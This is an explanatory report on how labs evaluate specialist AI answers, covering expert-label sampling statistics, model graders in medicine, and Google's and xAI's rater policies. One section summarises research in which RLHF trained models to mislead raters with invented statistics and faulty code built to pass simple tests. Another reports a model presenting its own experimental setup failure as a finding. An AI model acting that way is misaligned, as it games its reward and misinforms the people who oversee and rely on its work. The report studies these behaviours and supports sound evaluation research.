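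Another version of the abstract reports that Maven estimated the performance of one model in production as precisely as expert labels alone, while cutting labelling costs by 42%. Its estimate was indistinguishable from the expert-only one. This result comes from a single model, and other tasks may benefit less.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe Maven's estimates as less biased than those from crowd labels alone, which is weaker than calling them unbiased. Maven must make an assumption about how crowd and expert labels are related, while the weighted estimator relies only on random selection with known probabilities. A lab using a method like Maven should occasionally check its estimate against one from a random sample of expert ratings, especially after the crowd or the evaluated model changes.

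### How many expert reviews a study needs

These formulas can also tell a lab how many expert reviews to buy before a study starts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, begins with *n*\*, the number of reviews that an expert-only study would need for the desired precision. If *N* items have cheap ratings and the cheap ratings are put on the same scale as the expert's, Kim's variance formula implies that the number of expert reviews is

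*n* = *N* × (1 − *ρ*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *ρ*²).

The table applies this to a lab that wants the precision of 500 physician reviews.

| *ρ*² | Reviews with 1,000 cheap ratings | Reviews with 10,000 cheap ratings | Reviews with unlimited cheap ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 444 | 404 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 256 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 167 | 104 | 100 |

The last column is *n*\* × (1 − *ρ*²), the same limit that Dorner and colleagues derive. Going from 10,000 cheap ratings to an unlimited number saves at most six physician reviews in this table. Only a better grader would reduce the number of reviews much further. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worthwhile when *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human ratings.

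Kim also considers studies where the grader is better on some topics than others. In one example, 500 items have a *ρ*² of 0.8, another 500 have 0.3, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 expert reviews. The design with the fewest reviews uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. The ratio of reviews between the groups follows the same square-root rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues found. Reviewing 150 of the first group and 45 of the second would be equally precise but take more than twice as many reviews.

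Sampling both groups at the same rate, however, would take only about 101 reviews. In the cases Kim tried, varying the rate saved at most 12.9% of the reviews, and barely 2% when the two values of *ρ*² were 0.6 and 0.3. This is another reason to start with a fixed rate. The case for varying it is stronger when topics differ widely. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

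The weak point of any such plan is its estimate of *ρ*², which comes from a pilot study. Suppose a lab wants the precision of 200 expert reviews, finds a *ρ*² of 0.7 in the pilot and buys 65 expert reviews alongside 2,000 cheap ratings. If the true value is 0.5, the study will be only as precise as 125 expert reviews alone. A pilot of 30 items could easily be wrong by this much. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value, or calculating the number of reviews needed for a range of values.

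Labs that test many models would like to estimate the grader's errors once and reuse the correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) does this, spreading the cost of calibration across the systems it tests. It combined a cheap grader with expensive ratings of 5% of the items, and ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using the expensive rater on every item. But the expensive rater was another AI model, GPT-5, and the paper notes that a larger share of expensive ratings would have given more precise estimates.

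Dorner and colleagues warn that a grader's bias can differ widely between models, so a correction that works for one may be wrong for the next. If a grader overrates version 1 of a chatbot by 6 points and version 2 by 9, applying the first correction to both would make version 2 look 3 points better than it is. A lab can reuse an old correction to plan its sample, but it needs some new physician ratings of each version before it reports a score.

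## What non-experts miss when they grade specialist answers

Cheap ratings save expert time only if they mostly match the expert's verdicts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 questions from their own field and chose the better of two answers to each, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

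GPT-4, acting as the grader, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance agreement would be 50%. Telling it to act as an expert raised these figures to 68% and 64%, but with 25 questions per field, four points is about one question. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so even an excellent grader would have fallen well short of 100%.

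These models are now old, but the reasons the experts and GPT-4 gave for their choices are still useful. Experts rejected answers with outdated ideas about diet, and a psychologist objected to one that told readers what disorder they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed such harm and focused on whether an answer had followed the instructions. GPT-4 also tended to rate the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted something short enough for an anxious client to take in.

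### Newer comparisons in medicine

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores from seven published studies and had eight models score the same answers using the published rubrics. The table shows the best result among three leading models on each of five tasks.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
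|---|---|---|
| Difficult published diagnoses | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning on *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Real emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about managing a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Choosing the best model for each task overstates how well the models grade. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 30% of answers and Claude on 28%, and a lab would need physician scores to discover that Gemini was the best choice. The models' biases also changed from task to task. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published diagnoses, averaging 71% to the physicians' 88%, but it was the most lenient on the emergency cases.

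Other results vary just as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which graders agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. One grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a claim of "83% agreement with physicians" means little until the lab specifies which physicians. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that on complex tasks such as diagnosis, agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

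A grader can also do well on one criterion and badly on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of five model graders in which the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A lab should therefore check its grader against physicians on each criterion separately, and use it only where it does well.

Grading too leniently is more dangerous than grading too strictly. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model graders judged 50 answers, and each approved more of them than the stricter clinician did. Part of that gap comes from using the stricter clinician as the comparison, and 50 answers is a small sample.

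### Omissions and invented sources

If an answer describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, a rater who doesn't already know about the interaction can't tell from the answer that it is missing. The rater could at least check a wrong dose, because it would appear in the answer.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether model graders could find omissions in health answers. They used 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked harmful omissions, and 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. They tried three models with several kinds of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the graders scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on the clinician-marked answers and between 0.50 and 0.66 on the HealthBench conversations.

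Scores this low make the graders useless for deciding which answers to escalate. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a lab would have to send clinicians 90–92% of all answers, which is no better than choosing them at random. Adding examples to the instructions made the graders flag more answers but didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Even when a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. In 30.2% of cases, their reasons had nothing in common. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader wanted a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A lab that rewrote the answer to satisfy the grader would leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

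The HealthBench part of this evidence is weaker because DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to decide which answers met the clinicians' written criteria. The strongest grader they tested was GPT-5 Mini, so a leading model might do better. But the results were worse on the first set, which relied on clinicians' own marks.

Experts miss errors too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts testing a system that answers scholarly questions overlooked invented citations. The researchers suspect that the experts didn't know how often models make up references and had too little time to look them up. Checking that a reference exists takes no specialist knowledge, so a lab should give that job to a generalist or a program and have the expert judge whether the source supports the claim.

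### Random errors and shared errors

A lab might hope to correct generalists' mistakes by asking several of them and taking the majority verdict. Whether this works depends on why they err. It helps when the errors are random, as when one rater misreads a sentence and is usually outvoted by two who read it properly. Suppose each of three raters has a 70% chance of being right about a question and they judge independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

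If an answer misleads people, as the painkiller answer with the wrong maximum dose might, and each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288. The majority is then right about 35% of the time, less often than a single rater. This is a shared error, because something in the answer leads most raters to the same mistake.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
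|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

A rise in average accuracy can conceal a fall in accuracy on misleading questions. If a fifth of the questions are misleading, going from one rater to 25 raises overall accuracy from 64% to 82% but lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 40% to 15%. At $5 a rating, the 25 verdicts would cost $125, enough to pay for two physician reviews at $50 each.

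Panels of models have the same weakness. When Buckley and colleagues combined GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, the panel agreed with physicians on 83% of the published diagnoses, while GPT-5 alone agreed on 87%. On the 19-point rubric, the panel reached 44% and Gemini alone reached 68%, because the two poor graders lowered the panel's score. *AI Consilium* also reports that juries of model graders improved agreement with clinicians only slightly.

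A second expert tends to add more than a second model. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had experts and models assess research papers on microbes that cause cancer. When asked for a paper's limitations, the models mostly named the same ones, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

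So far the answers have stayed the same while the raters varied. But when a lab trains a model on raters' approval, the model can change in ways that exploit the raters' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a chatbot with a reward model.

The study used two tasks with known right answers to distinguish a better model from a more persuasive one. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write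 and run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, raters judged outputs the model produced before and after training, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on a reward learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

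| Task and source of the reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. In the first row, raters' error rate across all outputs rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. After training, raters caught only 34.9% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote of three such raters judging independently would catch about 28%.

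The raters kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after the model's training. But the outputs had become harder to fault. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics that raters found authoritative. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, yet it was harder to catch than the earlier model's program for the same problem, which had passed 58.3%.

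Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward rather than training itself caused the problem.

The experiment used small models and strict time limits, and it did not compare raters of different ability. A physician with half an hour might not have been persuaded by the same arguments. But generalist raters often work quickly too, so the time limits are reasonably realistic. The lab's own developers could also be fooled when they read a few outputs to check on progress. An automatic detector did little better than guessing on these models, although it had almost perfectly identified a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

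### How a grading error becomes a reward

The painkiller answer shows how one kind of missed error could spread. A generalist approves the clear paragraph with the wrong dose, and the lab adds that verdict to its training data. A reward model trained on many such verdicts gives higher scores to confident statements about doses, right or wrong, so the next version of the chatbot makes more of them. If the same generalists evaluate the new version, its approval rate goes up and the lab concludes that the chatbot has improved.

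A small number of expert verdicts may not stop this. Suppose generalists approve 70% of answers that confidently state a wrong dose and 60% of answers that give the right dose with a complicated warning about liver disease, while physicians approve 5% and 95%. If the reward is the average approval over all raters, physicians must supply more than a tenth of the verdicts for the right answers to get the higher reward. The lab with 500 physician reviews for 10,000 answers can supply only a twentieth. If it spreads them evenly, the wrong answers average 0.67 and the right ones 0.62, so training still favours the wrong dose. If it uses 200 of the reviews on the 200 answers about doses and discards the generalists' verdicts on those, the right answers average 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.05.

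Model graders can introduce the same fault. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and does not establish that grading errors in training caused this behavior.

### Epoch's hand-graded test

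Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its staff's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

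An earlier round in October helps explain how models with such high benchmark scores can fall short. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A generalist would see a precise percentage and a plausible conclusion, but a researcher who had run such experiments would suspect the setup.

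In October, the leading models' work met 65% of the rubric's items. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. The items the models met may also have been the easier ones. If a lab reports only the average rubric score, readers can mistake unusable work for work that is about two-thirds finished.

The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If November's had about as many, a 50-point difference on each of four tasks would produce the whole gap. The test is stronger evidence that skilled graders can find large differences between models with equal benchmark scores than it is that Fable is 17 points better at research work in general.

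In November Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign that GPT-5, Claude or Gemini favoured their own medical answers. Their graders followed a published rubric, which may have made the grades depend less on taste. A lab should test for this bias on its own tasks before it lets a model grade work from the same model family.

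### When a non-expert or a model is good enough

Lay users are better judges than experts of whether they understood a specialist answer and found it encouraging, as long as somebody else has checked that it is safe. The psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study preferred short answers partly because they expected long ones to overwhelm clients. A lab can test that expectation by showing clients the answers and asking what they would do next.

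Non-experts can also grade specialist work better when they have a professional's version to compare it with. An evaluator who can't say what a good architectural drawing needs may still notice what the professional included and the model left out. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, evaluators judge each AI product against one that a paid professional made. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test began.

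Rubrics break a hard judgement into smaller ones. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators and a model grader applied the same rubrics to one model's answers and agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 items. That agreement is strong evidence that both could apply the rubrics consistently, but it doesn't establish that a physician would have given the same verdicts or that the rubrics covered everything important.

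Buckley and colleagues brought a model grader closer to physicians by training it on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. The grader, PrecepTron, is a fairly small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. After training, it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, though physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time. Putting a few scored answers in the model's instructions was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. A lab with 500 physician reviews could use about 100 for this kind of training and others to check the result.

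A grader that copies physicians also copies the weaknesses of their scoring. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of a case, or about 40 words, and graded its answers with PrecepTron. GPT-5 still got credit for 42% of the difficult diagnoses, because the scoring rule accepted any list of ten possibilities that included the right one. When the right diagnosis had to come first, the figure fell to 12%.

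Graders other than experts may be accurate enough to help estimate an average score. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians and a model grader scored the same clinical intake notes, and on one data set their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the measure. By Kim's formula, with correlations in that range and unlimited cheap ratings, estimating an average score would take 44% to 74% fewer physician reviews.

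Some graders may already judge better than a single expert. On two of Buckley and colleagues' tasks, Claude agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another. A more accurate grader would produce this pattern, because two physicians disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, while a perfect grader disagrees with a physician only when that physician is wrong. A grader that had only learned the physicians' shared habits could also produce it, so agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

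A better test is to count the errors that someone can confirm. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 found three errors in the papers' statistics or presentation that the human evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two. But the human found four errors in how the papers presented their results, and the models caught only one of those, a miscalculated percentage. Some models also reported errors that did not exist. A lab could have the expert read each paper first, then confirm or reject each error the model reported.

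## Google and xAI change who rates specialist answers

Labs rarely publish their rules on who grades specialist answers, but two sets of decisions became public when people leaked instructions and emails to journalists. In December 2024 Google told contract raters to stop skipping subjects they did not know. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 people, mostly generalists, and said it would hire specialists.

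### Google removes the option to skip

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employs raters who check answers from Google's chatbot Gemini for qualities such as truthfulness. It used to instruct raters to skip prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". For example, a rater with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

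The new instructions, which TechCrunch obtained, read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

One rater objected that skipping had been meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also assess style and format, and said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help Google measure how well its systems work (full statement in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*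 (2024)).

The reply is reasonable for style and format, since a generalist can tell when an answer about heart rhythm is badly organised. It is less reassuring about facts. If Google uses the ratings to measure its systems, mistakes that most raters share can mislead it about which version is better, even if it never trains on the ratings.

Google also told Engadget that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, and pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released. The benchmark checks answers against material supplied with the question, so it would not detect a wrong dose in an answer to someone who supplied none.

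Non-experts were rating specialist answers before the rule changed. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which six Google contract workers said they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

### Where a skipped answer goes

The rater who objected assumed that a skipped prompt went to someone better qualified. The published wording of the old rule covers only the skipping, so the prompt may have gone to an expert, to the next available rater or to nobody.

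Sending a skipped question to the next rater would help, but non-experts could still give most of the ratings. Suppose a tenth of raters understand cardiology and always rate cardiology questions, while 70% of the others skip them and 30% rate them anyway. Out of every 100 raters who see a cardiology question, 10 experts and 27 non-experts will rate it, so experts supply 10 of every 37 ratings, compared with 10 of every 100 if nobody could skip. The other 27 come from non-experts who don't recognise that they should have skipped.

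If nobody rates the skipped prompts, the average score covers only the easier questions. Suppose Google wants to score 1,000 answers. Experts would accept 810 of the 900 answers on general subjects and 60 of the 100 on specialist subjects, so the true score is 87%. Generalists would judge the 900 correctly but accept 85 of the 100 specialist answers, because many of the wrong ones are well written.

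| Rule | Who judges the 100 specialist answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip, with an expert queue | Experts | 87% |
| Skip, without an expert queue | Nobody | 90% |
| Rate and add a note that nobody uses | Generalists | 89.5% |
| Rate and add a note that sends the answer to an expert | Generalists for style, experts for facts | 87% |

In this example, the old rule without an expert queue is slightly worse than the new rule with unused notes. But under the old rule, an analyst could see that the score is missing 100 ratings. The new rule fills that gap with generalists' guesses, which look like any other ratings unless someone checks the notes.

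The new rule could also be an improvement. If Google uses the notes to send answers to experts, it gets feedback on style from the generalist and a list of answers whose facts still need checking. Even without an expert for every answer, Google could have experts judge a random 25 of the 100 and use their verdicts to correct the average.

There are no public figures on how many prompts raters skipped, how many notes they now write or whether anyone acts on them. It is also unclear how Google combines a rating of "the parts you understand" with complete ratings. If a rater gives a clear but dangerous answer full marks for style and leaves its accuracy blank, its score depends on how Google treats the blank.

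### Tiers, time limits and layoffs

Google had access to raters with advanced degrees. It began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). But better-educated raters provide expert review only if the system sends them questions that match their knowledge.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an account from a rater with a doctorate. The rater said the employer had recruited experts in specific areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. Another rater, who worked on Google projects for GlobalLogic, had become skilled at evaluating a language model before her employer moved her to different tasks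 each day.

The survey also suggests that raters have little time to check unfamiliar facts. One worker on Google projects was closely monitored and had five minutes for each fact-checking task. Of the 69% of respondents whose jobs set expected times for tasks, more than half said the times were often too short for accurate work. Also, 46% of respondents said they received tasks outside their training at least several times a week.

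These percentages are rough. The organisers reached the survey's 160 respondents through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer. The respondents also worked for 28 vendors, many of which were not involved with Gemini.

More than 60% of respondents said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% said they did so every week. Raters can therefore skip a task because they don't know the subject or because it would worsen their average time. Google may have wanted to stop raters from avoiding slow tasks, although it has not given that as a reason. A lab that keeps a skip button could ask raters which reason applies, and stop timing the task when they escalate it.

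Raters at GlobalLogic also lost an informal way to get help. Fraizer reports that in early 2025 the company banned its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to circulate a survey about pay and conditions. Content moderators were later forbidden to ask one another too many questions, although they still had to maintain 97% accuracy. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes the union's complaint to the US labour regulator, which concerned the right to discuss pay. But limits on conversation also make it harder for a rater to find a colleague who knows about heart drugs.

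According to Fraizer, the number of GlobalLogic raters working on Google's products fell from about 1,800 in January 2025 to about 1,400 in May. More than 200 contract raters lost their jobs in August. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, was told only that the project was ramping down. According to Goreja, WIRED found internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could replace raters. That fits a move towards model graders but does not establish why the layoffs happened.

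### Do people on the front line call for help?

Both of Google's rules rely on raters to recognise and report the limits of their knowledge. Hospitals have studied a similar problem for decades. Many have a rapid-response team, a group with intensive-care skills that ward staff can call when a patient is getting worse. The ward nurse does the first pass and escalates by calling the team. Hospitals give nurses written criteria for calling, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, so they don't have to rely on instinct. Nurses can also call because they are seriously worried.

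The MERIT trial tested whether such teams save lives. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) reported it in *The Lancet* as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team (12) or continue as before (11). After four months of preparation, including staff training, they spent six months counting cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

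Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 compared with 5.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%.

That figure probably understates how often staff called. If a nurse called early and the team treated the patient successfully on the ward, the patient never went to intensive care and so was not counted in this group. The null result has other possible explanations. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in the two groups combined during the study, and 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a moderate benefit. Still, many patients met a written criterion and got no call, so clear criteria and training were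 not enough.

Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012) studied four Melbourne teaching hospitals in *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* Staff failed to respond appropriately to 42% of patients with unstable vital signs. In 69% of these cases they had recognised that the patient met the criteria for calling for help, and in 76% they were quite or very concerned. Interviews with 91 staff members pointed mainly to social and cultural reasons for not calling. Teaching raters to recognise their ignorance would not solve this problem. They also need to believe that escalating is normal and will not count against them.

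Hospitals have since tried to rely partly on software, rather than on the nurse's decision alone, by having it monitor patient records and send alerts. Who receives the alert seems to matter. In *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration in patients hospitalized on general medical wards*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) sent alerts to ward nurses. The software identified patients at much higher risk, but the alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts sent to a rapid response team*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) sent the alerts directly to that team instead. Patients went home about a day earlier on average, but deaths and transfers again did not fall.

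A later system had better results. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Californian hospital network introduced alerts at 19 hospitals in stages. Nurses working remotely reviewed each alert and contacted the rapid-response nurse at the hospital when necessary. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals where the system was not yet running. The network did not choose the order of the hospitals at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

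The strongest of these studies used nurses' behaviour as the signal. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check and write notes more often, even if they don't call anyone. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested software that detects this pattern and displays a risk level to the care team. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with 60,893 hospital stays, to use the software or not. The risk of death was 36% lower in units with the software, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% higher. The extra transfers are a drawback, but we would also expect them if staff were escalating sooner.

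A lab could look for similar signs in its raters, such as an unusually long time on one answer, repeated searches or a changed verdict. A strict five-minute limit would hide many of these signs. A deteriorating patient also usually has a measurable sign such as falling blood pressure, whereas the answer with the wrong painkiller dose gave the generalist no reason to hesitate. A lab would have to send such answers to experts by topic instead.

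### xAI replaces generalists with specialists

xAI calls its raters AI tutors. They label data, write examples and correct answers for its chatbot, Grok. In September 2025 they made up the company's largest team, about 1,500 people. On a Thursday night, xAI asked them to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. More than 200 did so. On Friday night, 12 September, at least 500 people learned by email that they had lost their jobs. "We no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions," the email explained.

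Business Insider obtained the email. Further evidence comes from the team's Slack channel, which fell from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 within hours, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). When Reuters asked for comment, xAI referred it to a post saying the company would "immediately surge our Specialist AI tutor team by 10x", Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports.

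xAI did not say how many specialists it had, so nobody outside can tell what ten times that number would be. At the time its website listed 13 open tutor positions, though one listing can cover many hires. In June 2026 the training team included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, xAI had met its promise only if it started with fewer than 100 specialists.

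By March 2026 xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) lists subjects such as distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities. The company also sought accountants, scientists and comedians, though comedians may reasonably disagree about whether a joke is funny.

On 3 June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had stopped hiring specialists, citing people with knowledge of the matter who did not expect the pause to be permanent. They said that the human resources department could not keep up with the number of applicants, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026). The team had also lost Jack Schwaiger, who ran training in medicine,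 law and science and left in April, and Jeffrey Weichsel, who led the finance work and left at a date Bhowmik does not give. Within days of the pause, however, xAI was looking for Chinese tutors, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reports.

The reasons for these decisions are much less certain than the decisions themselves. xAI said that specialists were "adding huge value", but it published no comparison of Grok's answers before and after the change, or of the two groups' error rates. It may have found that generalists could not judge Grok's harder answers, but it may also have replaced some generalists with model graders or wanted to cut costs. The reason for the hiring pause is also unclear. The anonymous sources describe an administrative bottleneck, while Bloomberg saw a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology. SpaceX had merged with xAI earlier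 in the year and was reorganising it, which could have caused a pause even if the specialists were doing excellent work.

Removing generalists also leaves the first pass to either specialists or a model grader, and xAI has not said publicly which it chose. Specialists would spend expensive hours on answers that need no expertise. They may not be better at the first pass either, as the test results of physicians who screened cervical smears alone suggest. A model grader would miss some errors, so xAI would need some of its specialists' time to find them.

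### Employing experts or hiring them through contractors

xAI recruited its tutors itself, while most of its rivals rely heavily on outside firms. An employer can record how often each expert errs on each kind of answer, which is the information that a deferral system needs. It can also ask an expert to explain a verdict or help rewrite a rubric. These advantages take time to build up, and they disappear when people leave. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, the median data worker had been with their employer for a year. xAI's direct employment was no more stable for the 500 tutors who lost access to its systems the night they were dismissed.

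When raters are contractors, information passes through more companies. A rater on Gemini may work for a staffing agency, which supplies GlobalLogic, which serves Google. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that one GlobalLogic rater told *The Guardian* that the raters had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". A rater who doesn't know whether a verdict will train the model or only measure it can't tell how cautious to be. The chain also makes it less clear who is responsible for the raters. Google says that their employers are responsible for their working conditions, yet Google decided that raters should no longer skip specialist prompts.

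A contractor can even reverse the usual order by having generalists judge experts' work. A former worker on the rating platform Outlier, a specialist in business, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a non-specialist had marked their work down. Managers encouraged such workers to complete more tasks to raise their average rather than appeal, because handling an appeal took too much labour.

Contractors are better for covering many subjects. Suppose a lab needs 150 hours a year from specialists in each of 30 fields. That is 4,500 hours, a little over two full-time jobs, but no two or three people could cover all 30 fields. The lab would do better to hire 30 contractors for a few weeks' work each. It would also avoid screening thousands of applicants itself, which reportedly overwhelmed xAI.

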